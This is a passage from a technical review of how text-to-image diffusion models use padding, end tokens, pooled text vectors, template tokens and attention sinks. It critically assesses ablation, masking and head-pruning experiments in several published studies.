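LDM is an early latent diffusion model, and LLaMA-UNet joins a language model to a U-Net. The sixth model, Stable Diffusion XL, also has frozen encoders and did not use the prompt's padding either.

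Unlike a frozen encoder, the encoder of LLaMA-UNet learned to store information useful for generating images in the padding. Padding alone even gave images closer to the normal ones than the words alone did. Replacing the vector for "red" in that model could therefore leave most of the information about the colour in place. The padding nearest the prompt held the most information. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

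Only two of the models have trained encoders, and they differ from the other four in many ways. A second test gives better evidence that training is the cause. The language model in LLaMA-UNet had been adapted by adding small matrices, and when the researchers scaled these down, fewer padding positions held information about the prompt.

Encoders from the CLIP family have another place where the prompt survives. CLIP's training compares a picture with the vector of a special end token, so that vector summarises the whole text. When *Padding Tone* kept only the end token and replaced everything else, the CLIP score fell from 0.34 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. Anyone who replaces only the vector for "red" in these models leaves the summary untouched. (CLIP score is weak on colours, so these figures don't tell us how well the end token preserves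 "red" in particular.)

*STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier findings that the padded end tokens after the prompt are crucial for image quality and too entangled to change one concept in isolation. This seems to conflict with the KID of 0.02 for Stable Diffusion 2. The studies may have counted different tokens as padding. If the first end token counts as part of the prompt, it can supply the summary while the rest of the padding is blank.

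In a CLIP model, replacing the end-token and padding vectors with those from a prompt encoded without the word removes it more thoroughly. The remaining words keep their original vectors, so "cube" may still contain some information about "red", because each token's vector in CLIP also depends on the tokens before it.

### One token for a whole expression

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used the same replacement to study how words share information. They collected 1,053 prompts and identified the expressions in them, such as "pelican" or "golden gate bridge". For each token of an expression, they kept its vector, put padding vectors in all the other positions, and generated pictures. A vision-language model then judged whether the pictures showed what the expression described.

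In FLUX.1-schnell, at least one token was enough by itself to produce the expression in 89% of cases. T5, the main text encoder of FLUX, splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican by itself. In expressions of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the expression by themselves.

Researchers therefore have to replace all the tokens of an expression together. Replacing only "pe" would leave the pelican in the picture, and they might conclude that the generator doesn't need the word. With the encoders of SDXL-Turbo and SANA, another generator, the token that suffices is typically the last one in the expression, because those encoders pass information only forwards. T5 passes it in both directions, and Kaplan and colleagues found no simple rule for which token will suffice. They did train a linear classifier that predicts from the vectors alone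 which tokens are redundant, with 83% accuracy.

They next replaced all the tokens that had failed to produce their expression and kept the rest. Across 339 prompts, the share of correct pictures rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, with 14 prompts corrected and two broken. A general disturbance should have broken more, since 283 pictures were correct beforehand and only 56 were wrong, so the removed tokens do seem largely redundant. It is less certain that removing them improves pictures. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how many failures an arbitrary change repairs.

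In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of expressions had no single token that sufficed, compared with 11% in FLUX. However, every single-token test also replaced CLIP's end token, which normally supplies much of the meaning. Images generated from the end token alone matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt. A low score for a word's own tokens in a CLIP model is therefore weak evidence about whether the word reaches the generator.

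### How often words leak into each other

Kaplan and colleagues measured how often an expression's vectors carry information about another expression in the prompt. They generated one image from the expression's vectors as encoded in the full prompt, and another from the expression encoded by itself. If another expression from the prompt appeared only in the first image, its information must have come from the context. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (10.7%). In FLUX it happened about equally often in both directions. In SANA the share was 17.5%.

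For many prompts, replacing a word's token should remove most of that word's information. In "a green dog", for example, the vector for "dog" held no visible trace of "green". But the 10.7% figure is rough, because the automatic judge agreed with people on 81% of a sample of these cross-expression cases, so its error rate was higher than the rate it was measuring. The test also detects only traces strong enough to put a visible object into a picture made from one expression. Weak traces of "red" in several other tokens could go undetected and still colour the cube when the generator uses all the tokens together.

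Context can also change what a word means. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" leads the model to draw a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues gathered 110 prompts with such misreadings and replaced the affected word's vectors with ones encoded without the misleading context. The share of images with the wrong meaning fell from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1-dev and from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1-schnell. The starting rates are high because the prompts were chosen for this error, but the drop is good evidence that the encoder caused most of the errors.

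### Content that enters the text during generation

An MMDiT updates its text tokens in every block, so a blank padding vector that replaces "red" can pick up content inside the generator.

*Padding Tone* examined this with a second intervention. The researchers ran the full prompt and an all-padding prompt through the generator side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they replaced either the words or the padding with the corresponding states from the all-padding run. In FLUX, they compared the resulting pictures with the normal picture and with the prompt:

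| States kept from the prompt | Similarity to the normal picture | CLIP score with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |

FLUX's padding tokens alone had been nearly useless at the encoder's output, but inside the generator they held enough information to produce pictures that partly fit the prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", padding alone produced a picture with a cosy style that did not match the prompt well.

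These padding states can contain information about the prompt only if they come from a run in which the words were present. The third row is therefore a transplant, much like the one by Yang and colleagues, and it shows that the padding can steer a picture. The second row tests whether the generator needs the padding, and there the fit to the prompt did not change. The experiment does not show whether the content in the padding came from the words or from the half-formed picture. Blocking the padding's attention to image tokens would distinguish these possibilities.

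Together with the encoder tests, these results divide the six models into three groups. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL do not use the padding tokens, LDM and LLaMA-UNet add information to them during text encoding, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add information to them during image generation.

Removing the padding had a larger effect on FLUX than blanking it. Without padding, the pictures for "a boy visiting a zoo" contained vague animal shapes or a cross between a giraffe and a horse. The softmax example suggests that one reason may be that blank padding still takes a share of the attention, while removing several hundred tokens raises the weight of every remaining token.

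Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that text tokens pick up information about the state of the picture. They used prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", for which FLUX.1-dev sometimes leaves out an object. For each attention head, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the key vector of the word "book" whether the finished picture would contain a book. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 91.0% in the best middle-layer head. Of 1,368 heads, 300 exceeded 80%.

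The classifiers most likely used information from the picture that arrived through joint attention. If they had only learned which objects FLUX tends to omit, they should also have worked on the early layers, which hold the identity of the word too, but they failed there.

Baek and colleagues then shifted the keys of the object words in the direction that separates "missing" from "present", in the 300 best heads and during the early steps. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects, and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. Later computation therefore responds to these keys, which the classifiers alone could not establish. *NitroFusion2* (2026) uses the same flow for a different purpose. It trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, on the text tokens' attention outputs because they vary with the picture and still belong to particular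 words.

Padding vectors take part in this exchange even when there is no prompt. *Seg4Diff* (2025) generated pictures from an empty prompt and found that individual padding tokens attended to distinct regions of the image. If "red" is replaced with padding only at the encoder's output, that position will probably fill with image content. If the picture already has a red patch, perhaps because the removal began at step 10, the text tokens can take in the colour from it and pass it back.

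Restoring the blank state before every block, as *Padding Tone* did, prevents this at the removed position. So does masking the token in every block so that no text or image query attends to it. Neither method stops "cube" from picking up redness from the image. That would require also blocking the text tokens' attention to the image, which is a larger intervention and needs its own control run with "red" left in place.

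### The pooled vector as a second copy of the prompt

Masking or replacing a token in FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 also leaves the pooled CLIP vector in place.

Starodubcev and colleagues measured how much this vector matters by setting it to zero. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77 tokens, and for comparison they removed the main text encoder's tokens instead. The table gives CLIP scores multiplied by 100. HiDream-Fast is another transformer-based generator, whose main encoder is the language model Llama:

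| Model and prompts | Full text input | Without the pooled vector | Without the main encoder's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, short | 30.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, long | 33.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 30.3 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 32.9 | 32.9 | 16.8 |

They conclude that the pooled vector contributes little in its usual role, and the third column supports this except on short prompts in FLUX. The last column is more relevant to token removal. Removing every T5 token lowered FLUX's score on short prompts by only 1.2 points. The pooled vector seems to matter little when the text tokens are present, but it can supply much of a short prompt's content without them. It can't do this in HiDream-Fast, where scores collapse without the Llama tokens.

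CLIP score may overstate the importance of the pooled vector, because CLIP produces both the score and the vector. On short prompts, FLUX's score on ImageReward, a preference metric, fell from 6.2 to 4.5 without the pooled vector and to 1.5 without the T5 tokens. By that measure, the tokens matter much more, though the pooled vector still makes a difference.

When removing "red" from FLUX's text conditioning, it is safest to recompute the pooled vector from the prompt without that word. Setting the vector to zero would also remove its information about the cube and the sphere, so the change in the picture would not be due to "red" alone.

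Leaving a pooled vector in place could also distort the experiments with padding and single tokens, because the picture could then show the prompt whichever tokens the researcher kept. The results make this unlikely. In *Padding Tone*'s encoder test, pictures from FLUX's padding alone matched the prompt hardly better than pictures from blank padding. Kaplan and colleagues found that "pe" and "an" produced no pelican, and a pooled vector for the whole prompt would probably have produced one.

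### Removing words to compare attention heads

Removing a word can also help find the heads that respond to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) deleted one word at a time from Stable Diffusion prompts, keeping the seed fixed. They recorded how much each token contributed in each cross-attention head, with and without the word, and computed the divergence between the two distributions, which they call the spike score. They report that heads specialise and that the pattern changes over the denoising steps.

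Here we intervene on the prompt and only measure the heads. Part of any divergence between a head's attention weights with and without a token comes from the softmax itself. In the example, removing the first token changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The total variation distance, a common measure of divergence, is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is 0.67, exactly the weight of the removed token. If nothing else in the head changes, this measure would reproduce the ordinary attention map, and a head could score highly just because it had attended to the word. Other divergence measures also react to the missing weight. Comparing only the remaining tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to one in both runs, would remove this part.

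Two other causes can raise the score. Removing a word makes the encoder give the remaining words new vectors, and after the first step the two runs have different latents, so a head may be responding to the changed picture. Measuring both prompts on the same saved latents rules out the second cause. Ablation can test whether a high-scoring head carries the word's meaning into the picture. If it does, zeroing it with the word present should have much the same effect as removing the word, and zeroing other heads in the layer should not.

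### When removing a word changes nothing

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that a word can easily seem irrelevant when it is removed from a caption. They ran a deterministic sampler backwards on captioned photographs to find the noise that would produce each one, then generated the picture again from that noise with one word missing from the caption. For a photograph of a woman in a hospital, leaving out "bed" had no effect because the rest of the caption already implied a bed.

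They express this with conditional mutual information, a measure of what a word adds once the rest of the caption is known. For a picture x, a word y and the remaining caption c, they estimate it as

i(x; y | c) = ½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c)‖² dα

where x_α is the picture with noise added, α sets the noise level, and ε̂ is the network's noise prediction. The formula compares the predictions with and without the word and adds up the squared differences over all noise levels. In one caption, "airplane" told the model a lot about the picture by itself but almost nothing once "turboprop" was there too.

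Over a set of captioned photographs, this quantity predicted how much removing a word would change the image much better than attention did. Removing a word could make no difference even when the word received strong attention over the right object. The comparison slightly favours this quantity, because calculating it already involves removing the word and measuring how the prediction changes, which is close to a single-step version of the full experiment. When a small change to the caption altered the whole picture, neither measure predicted well which pixels would change.

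So an unchanged picture means that the word was unnecessary in that prompt, not that the generator attaches no meaning to it. Combining removal with the opposite test, in which the researcher keeps only that word and blanks the rest, can separate these possibilities:

| Picture without the word | Picture from the word alone | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Contains the concept | The word supplies it, and nothing else fully replaces it |
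| Stays the same | Contains the concept | The word has meaning but is redundant here |
| Changes | Lacks the concept | The word works only with others, or the removal did general damage |
| Stays the same | Lacks the concept | No visible influence in this prompt |

Both tests should treat the pooled vector, the end token and the padding in the same way. Otherwise, the "word alone" condition may still include a summary of the whole prompt.

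If removing a token has no effect because copies of its information exist elsewhere, removing the copies too should reveal the effect. In FLUX, a researcher can replace the token alone, recompute the pooled vector alone, and then do both. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones, each source compensated for the loss of the other. If the word is redundant because of what the generator learned in training, there is no copy to remove. Deleting "red" from "a red strawberry" will leave a red strawberry, since nearly all strawberries in the training pictures were red. Changing the word to "blue" is more informative, because if the strawberry turns blue, the generator uses the colour word even though removing "red" made no difference.

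The last row of the table also needs care, because in 88% of the cases where no single token sufficed in FLUX, Kaplan and colleagues found that the object was also missing from images made with all the expression's tokens. They then passed the encoder's vectors for these expressions to T5's own decoder and prompted it to describe them. The description was accurate in 67% of these cases, so the text encoder's output contained the meaning but the generator failed to draw it. For "tuba", the decoder described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece.

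## Testing tokens that draw attention but carry no prompt words

Some tokens in a transformer, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. In image generators, they can be padding, the chat format around a prompt, or a patch in the corner of the picture, none of which describes what to draw.

Sinks are useful for testing whether a token that receives a lot of attention is also important for the picture. Some methods for speeding up generators assume so, because they keep the most attended tokens and drop others, as Wu and Summa point out. The usual measure is the average weight that token j receives from all N tokens in the sequence:

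m_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij

In layer 12 of Stable Diffusion 3, the top token of each head gets about 9.5% of the attention on average, roughly 400 times the share of about 0.02% it would get if attention were spread evenly over 4250 tokens.

### Attention and contribution

A heavily attended token with a value near zero adds almost nothing to the output. Because attention weights sum to one, a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token has useful information. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes sinks as tokens that receive this surplus attention.

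*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared how much attention sinks receive with how much they contribute to the output in vision-language models. In models whose layers all attend to the whole sequence, sinks among the image tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. But in Gemma-4, where some layers can't attend to the sink in the text, the image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary size and did contribute.

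Telling these cases apart requires an intervention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds of intervention, changing a sink's value and masking the sink. As with prompt words, masking also raises the weights of the other tokens. If an empty sink had 90% of a head's attention, masking it would multiply the other tokens' weights by ten, which could harm the output by itself.

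### Where the sinks are

In language models, the attention sink is usually the first token. Wu and Summa identified the most attended token in Stable Diffusion 3 separately for every head and denoising step, instead of assuming it would be the first. It was the first token less than 0.2% of the time. Of 48,000 recorded sinks, 47,999 were text tokens, but they didn't establish whether these were words, end tokens or padding.

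*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* identifies the sinks in Qwen-Image. After the encoder's fixed system message is removed, five template tokens remain after the prompt: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Over the 553 GenEval prompts, these five tokens received 76% of the attention from image tokens to the text. The marker that closes the user's turn received the most attention of any text token in 54% of cases.

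The template's 76% share depends on the length of the prompt. GenEval prompts have about eight tokens. On DPG-Bench, where prompts average 82 tokens, the template's share was 29%. Attention per token varied less, with a template token receiving 6.4 times as much as a prompt token on GenEval and 7.2 times as much on DPG-Bench. FLUX.2 keeps its whole system message, and its 33 template tokens received 92% of the attention to text on GenEval. The word "that", from the system message, was often the top sink.

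Li and colleagues found a different pattern in FLUX.1-dev. Text position 7 was the top token in 13% of heads, the last of the 512 text positions in 6%, and the patch in the picture's bottom-left corner in 3%. The share of sinks among the image tokens rose from 41% early in the run to 50% late. In Infinity-2B, the first token was the top sink in 38% of heads and among the top five in all of them. Infinity is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture in sequence and each part can attend only to itself and earlier parts. It starts from a 1×1 grid and works up to the full picture over 13 scales.

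Mostly the same heads have strong sinks on different sets of prompts. In all three models that Li and colleagues studied, the heads' concentration scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench had a correlation of at least 0.98. But the position of the top sink varied widely from prompt to prompt in 92% of FLUX heads on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, compared with 7% on GenEval. A researcher who picks a sink position on short prompts therefore needs to find it again before testing long ones.

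### What masking the sinks does to the picture

Wu and Summa masked the top tokens of each head by subtracting 10,000 from their attention scores. For the 553 prompts, the table sets the CLIP results given earlier beside two other measures:

| Masked in each head | Change in CLIP score (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
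| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

All the CLIP changes are smaller than the equivalence margin of 0.002. With five tokens masked, the learned preference score HPS-v2 fell by 0.0020 (p = 0.001), which is less than 1% of its value. (Another table in the paper gives CLIP changes of similar size but partly with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

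CLIP score is weak on colours and counts, so BLIP2-VQA, a model that answers questions about a picture, gives more convincing evidence. Its score changed by 0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to +0.0040. Wu and Summa took only the prompts from GenEval and didn't run its object detector, which would have tested counts and positions directly.

Masking sinks did change the images. To check whether masking any token would do the same, Wu and Summa compared sinks with random tokens on 64 prompts, masking the same tokens in every head of layer 12. Masking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, and masking one random token gave 0.053, a ratio of about 6.5. With five tokens masked, LPIPS was 0.436 for sinks and 0.104 for random tokens, a ratio of about 4.

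Wu and Summa's comparison can't fully separate the effect of removing sinks from the effect of removing text tokens, although they call the shift specific to sinks. The sinks are nearly all text, but if they drew the random tokens from the whole sequence, nearly all of those were image tokens. In a separate test, masking the most attended text tokens gave an LPIPS of 0.160, and masking the most attended image tokens gave 0.037. Much of the sixfold difference between sinks and random tokens could therefore come from removing text. Random text tokens would be a better control.

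The two conditions also removed very different amounts of attention. A sink with 9.5% of the attention receives as much as 400 average tokens combined, but masking it changed the picture only about six times as much as masking a random token. This suggests that the sink contributes far less to the picture than its share of attention implies, although LPIPS need not grow in proportion to the size of a disturbance. To control for the difference, an experiment could mask enough random text tokens to remove the same total attention.

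Masking more sinks did lower the preference score HPS-v2, by 0.005 for the top ten and 0.020 for the top 50, relative to masking the same number of random tokens. Both intervals exclude zero. CLIP score did not clearly change even with 50 sinks masked, but its interval was too wide to show that masking sinks and masking random tokens are equivalent. The evidence that sinks are dispensable is therefore good for masking one token in one to three layers, and weaker for heavier masking.

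Some of the supporting experiments are weaker than the main one. The tests of partial masking and replaced value vectors used 32 prompts. The reported check on partial masking measured attention to the first token in the sequence. That token is almost never a sink, so it is unclear whether these runs targeted the actual sinks. Under complete masking, ImageReward changed by −0.030 (interval −0.120 to +0.029). That interval includes a fall more than twice the 0.05 that Wu and Summa allowed for the average change.

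The FID values are also puzzling. Masking one token in layer 12 gave an FID of 432 against the normal pictures, while changing the seed gave about 115. Wu and Summa conclude that masking changes pictures while keeping them within the model's normal range of output, but an FID nearly four times the seed baseline doesn't show that. It is also hard to reconcile with an LPIPS of 0.19, because slightly altered versions of the same pictures should be closer to the originals than pictures from new seeds are. These FIDs should carry little weight until someone repeats the measurements.

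### The same cuts in FLUX, Z-Image and Infinity

Li and colleagues chose the 50 heads in each model that concentrate most strongly on a single token, and tried three interventions there. They lowered the sinks' attention scores by 10, set the sinks' values to zero, or removed the heads. Lowering a score by 10 multiplies its exponential by about 0.00005, so it is nearly the same as masking. The table gives the average percentage change in GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPSv2 and ImageReward:

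| Intervention in the 50 heads | FLUX.1-dev | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the sinks lowered | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Values of the sinks zeroed | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Heads removed | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In the first row, discouraging attention to sinks hardly affects the two diffusion models' scores, which agrees with Wu and Summa. From the second row, Li and colleagues infer that the sinks' values carry useful information. But masking scales up the other tokens' weights, and zeroing the sinks' values does not. In a head that gives 90% of its attention to sinks, zeroing therefore leaves an output vector only a tenth as long as masking does. The shorter output could explain why zeroing does more harm, even if the values held nothing useful. Replacing each sink's value with the value from another prompt would test whether the content matters while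 keeping the output's length roughly normal.

Averaging percentage changes over four scores gives too much weight to ImageReward, which has no natural zero. When Li and colleagues removed 100 heads from Z-Image, GenEval fell by 6.2%, DPG-Bench by 0.6%, HPSv2 by 2.0% and ImageReward by 14.5%. ImageReward accounts for more than 60% of the reported average of −5.84%, so the separate scores are more informative.

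In the next experiment, they removed sinks at fixed positions. When they removed Infinity's first token starting at the first scale, its GenEval score fell from 64.56 to 11.37. The score was 22.78 when they started at the second scale and 53.82 at the third. At the fourth it was close to normal, at 62.90, but the DPG-Bench score was still eight points down. In FLUX, removing the tokens at positions 7, 511 and 4544 (the bottom-left corner patch) throughout the run lowered GenEval only from 67.14 to 64.81, and DPG-Bench and ImageReward rose slightly.

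This is the largest effect of removing a sink in any of the three studies, but the token may matter because of its position rather than the attention it draws. At the first scale, Infinity's first token is the whole picture so far, and at the second it is the only earlier part of the picture that the new tokens can attend to. The harm shrinks as other tokens become available. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as sensitivity of a pathway, not as an isolated effect of sinks.

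The small GenEval loss in FLUX may occur because position 7 (counting from 0) holds part of an object's name in some of the longer prompts. In prompts of about eight tokens, that position often falls near the end. Losing one token out of 80 matters less in DPG-Bench prompts. Checking which token stood at position 7 in the prompts that failed would show whether this explanation is right.

### Following an apple through the template tokens

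Wu and Summa removed what other tokens receive from a sink. The experiments on Qwen-Image's template tokens also examined what the sinks receive from other tokens, and this led to a very different account of the sinks' role.

The researchers first tested whether the template tokens carry the prompt when they leave the text encoder. They averaged the tokens' output vectors over 100 GenEval prompts and substituted the average for the template vectors of 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the normal picture was 0.99 and the mean 0.93, because most pictures barely changed and a few changed a lot. In some of the failures, the object disappeared and the model generated a portrait of a person, as it does for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance largely repaired the failures. Swapping the template vectors of two prompts also left the main object in place. These tokens therefore carry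 very little of the information needed to generate the picture when they leave the encoder.

The researchers next used a version of Qwen-Image-2512 that its makers had trained to generate images in two steps, but ran it for only one. They generated "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of selected attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. The model has 1,440 heads, 24 in each of its 60 blocks. The researchers ranked them by the amount of attention from image tokens to the prompt words, and added heads to the copied set one group at a time.

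Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt made the picture drift towards the portrait and didn't produce a banana. Starting with the heads that attended least turned the apple into a banana after about 18% of the heads. The paper concludes that attending to the prompt and carrying the object are separate functions.

The result shows that attention to the prompt words is a poor guide to which heads can transfer an object. It is weaker evidence about the template tokens, because heads that pay little attention to the prompt words may attend to the template, the rest of the picture, or both. The transplant also copied the image tokens' own keys and values from the banana run. The researchers compared only two orders of heads. Testing a random order and one that starts with the heads that attend most to the template would show whether those heads matter more than others for transferring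 the object.

Of the first 270 heads in the successful order, 89 are in blocks 1 to 10, 96 in blocks 11 to 50 and 85 in blocks 51 to 60. The early group alone changed the apple cleanly into a banana, the middle group hardly changed it, and the late group produced a distorted banana. According to the paper, the early blocks determine the object, the middle blocks carry it forward and the late blocks refine it. But the late group may produce a banana simply because the values copied into the last ten blocks come from a nearly finished prediction of one.

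To trace how the template tokens acquire the object, the researchers masked part of what these tokens attend to, starting at the first block and extending the mask to more blocks. When the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, the apple stayed largely intact. When they couldn't attend to the image, the object was gone once the mask covered two blocks. Masking the first block alone had little effect. From this the paper proposes a path in three stages:

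1. In the first block, image tokens take the object's identity from the prompt.
2. In the second block, template tokens take it from the image tokens.
3. In later blocks, image tokens get it back from the template tokens.

The first two stages fit the masking results, but the two masks differ greatly in size. One hides the two tokens of "An apple", while the other hides the entire image and leaves the template tokens only a handful of text tokens to attend to. The template tokens' states may then be unlike anything later blocks normally receive, which could erase the apple whether or not those tokens had carried it.

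It is also unclear why masking only the first two blocks makes the apple disappear, since the template tokens can still take the object from the image in the third. In the full model, image tokens pay almost no attention to the template in the first block, and this attention doesn't reach half its later level until block 11. Filling the template one block late should therefore do little harm. One could test for general damage by giving the masked template tokens their average attention output over many other prompts. If the apple survived, that would mean the original masking had harmed the picture by producing unusual states.

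A test in the paper's appendix qualifies the claim about the third stage. The researchers copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, in progressively more blocks. The apple broke down early, but no banana appeared, even with all 60 blocks changed. Doing the same with the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until nearly all blocks were included, and didn't produce a banana either. The template tokens can therefore disrupt the object, but they can't determine it without the image tokens. The paper acknowledges that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's meaning.

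All this tracing used a distilled model, a single denoising step, a default seed of 42 and a few prompt pairs judged by eye. Similar head transplants on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo gave the same pattern, which makes the ranking result more general but doesn't settle what the ranking means.

### Removing heads by what they attend to

The pruning experiment used the full Qwen-Image-2512 and all of GenEval. The researchers removed 288 of the 1,440 heads for the last 80% of the denoising steps and chose the heads in three ways:

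| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Most attention from image to prompt words | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Most attention from image to template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing the template-reading heads lowered the score by 6.5 points and removing the prompt-reading heads lowered it by 0.6, so the template-reading heads matter more at this stage. Removing random heads did by far the most damage, probably because they include many heads whose image tokens attend to one another. In a separate test, silencing even a small fraction of those heads broke the picture into unconnected patches. Heads that attend strongly to either kind of text therefore mattered less than the average head.

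The paper overstates its result when it calls the prompt-reading heads "causally inert". Pruning started only after the first fifth of the run because the early steps are more sensitive, and earlier experiments suggest that text has much of its influence in those steps. In the transplant, swapping the prompt-reading heads pushed the apple towards a portrait. If the heads were inert, it should have stayed an apple. Even the late pruning visibly harms the images. With 360 heads removed, which saves 20% of the computation in joint attention, GenEval fell only to 74.7, but HPSv3 fell from 9.56 to 8.76 and LPIPS was 0.39.

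Li and colleagues got a different order on Z-Image. They removed 50 heads throughout the run, choosing those that concentrate most on a single token of any kind:

| Heads removed from Z-Image | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Average change over four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 87.41 | |
| 50 most concentrated | 72.94 | 87.06 | −2.36% |
| 50 random (three sets) | 74.02 | 86.91 | −1.84% |
| 50 least concentrated | 74.32 | 87.02 | −1.60% |

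The model scored slightly lower on GenEval without the most concentrated heads than without the random ones, but slightly higher on DPG-Bench. With three random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. These results are weak evidence that sink heads matter more than others.

### Which disagreements are real

The three studies used similar words for quite different experiments:

| Study | Models and text encoders | What it changed | Where | Main measures |
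|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Summa | Stable Diffusion 3 (CLIP and T5), some tests on SDXL (CLIP) | 1 to 5 tokens per head, up to 50 in some tests | Attention scores in one to three layers; values in small tests | CLIP score, HPS-v2, ImageReward, LPIPS |
| *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* | Qwen-Image (chat model) | All 5 template tokens, or up to 1,440 heads | Encoder output, what template tokens attend to, head projections and outputs | Visible object, DINOv3 similarity, GenEval, HPSv3 |
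| Li and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev (CLIP and T5), Z-Image (chat model), Infinity-2B (T5) | Sinks in 50 heads, three fixed positions, or 20 to 100 heads | Attention scores, values, head outputs | GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPSv2, ImageReward |

The claims that sinks aren't needed and that sinks maintain the object seem to conflict mostly because they come from different interventions. Wu and Summa stopped other tokens from attending to a few sinks in at most three layers, which left the remaining layers free to use them. The Qwen-Image experiment prevented all five template tokens from attending to the image, from the first block onwards. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, so that experiment can't be repeated there, but a researcher could mask one or all of the template tokens in Qwen-Image, in one layer or in all, and measure CLIP score and GenEval. That would show whether the results differ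 because of the models or because of how many tokens and layers were masked.

Sinks seem to fall on different kinds of tokens in different models. Almost all are text tokens in the tested layers of Stable Diffusion 3, up to half are image tokens in FLUX, and template tokens dominate the attention to text in Qwen-Image. Some of this difference could come from the choice of layers and the number of top tokens counted. Infinity also differs greatly from the diffusion models, though this may have more to do with the order in which it builds a picture than with attention.

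It is still unclear whether heads with strong sinks matter more than random heads. Removing template-reading heads harmed Qwen-Image much less than removing random ones, while removing concentrated heads harmed Z-Image slightly more. But the Qwen-Image experiment left the early steps untouched, whereas the Z-Image experiment covered the whole run. The two also ranked heads differently, since a concentrated head may attend to a word or a corner of the picture instead of a template token. Running both rankings on one model, for all steps and with at least 19 random sets, would make the results comparable.

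### How an empty token acquires content

A token that carries no prompt information at the input can still matter later because joint attention updates its state. Suppose a single number measures how strongly a token's state represents "apple". The prompt token starts at 1, and the image and template tokens start at 0. In the first block, the image tokens receive 0.2 from the prompt token. In the second, the template tokens receive half of that from the image tokens and rise to 0.1. In later blocks, the image tokens can receive "apple" information from the template tokens.

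Replacing the template's input with an average from other prompts changes nothing in this example, because the input and the average are both 0. Replacing the template's state after the second block would remove 0.1. An ablation at the encoder's output therefore can't show that a token is unimportant throughout the generator. In models with cross-attention, such as SDXL, a token that starts without prompt information doesn't gain any later.

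Such a token may be useful because it collects information from the whole picture in one place, where every image token can reach it. *Padding Tone* found something similar in FLUX, where many padding tokens have high attention weights over the main objects. When the researchers kept only the padding states inside the generator, the first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.21, nearly as high as the 0.22 for all of it. Those positions come directly after the prompt, as the template tokens do in Qwen-Image.

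However, tokens that gain content may still be unnecessary. When *Padding Tone* kept FLUX's padding blank throughout, the model followed the prompt equally well by CLIP score. Nobody has reported the equivalent test on Qwen-Image's template tokens.

Register tokens, which developers add on purpose, show that sinks can have different roles within one model. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), some registers in image generators developed very large states and little else, while others encoded information about the whole image. Li and colleagues trained one register token for FLUX with the rest of the model frozen, and GenEval rose from 67.14 to 68.85. They suggest that the register takes over some of the sinks' attention, but it was the top sink in only 0.53% of heads, and position 7's share fell only from 12.95% to 12.44%. The gain may instead come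 from training the new token to act as a small learned addition to the prompt. A second register, trained the same way but hidden from the heads with strong sinks, would help separate the two explanations.

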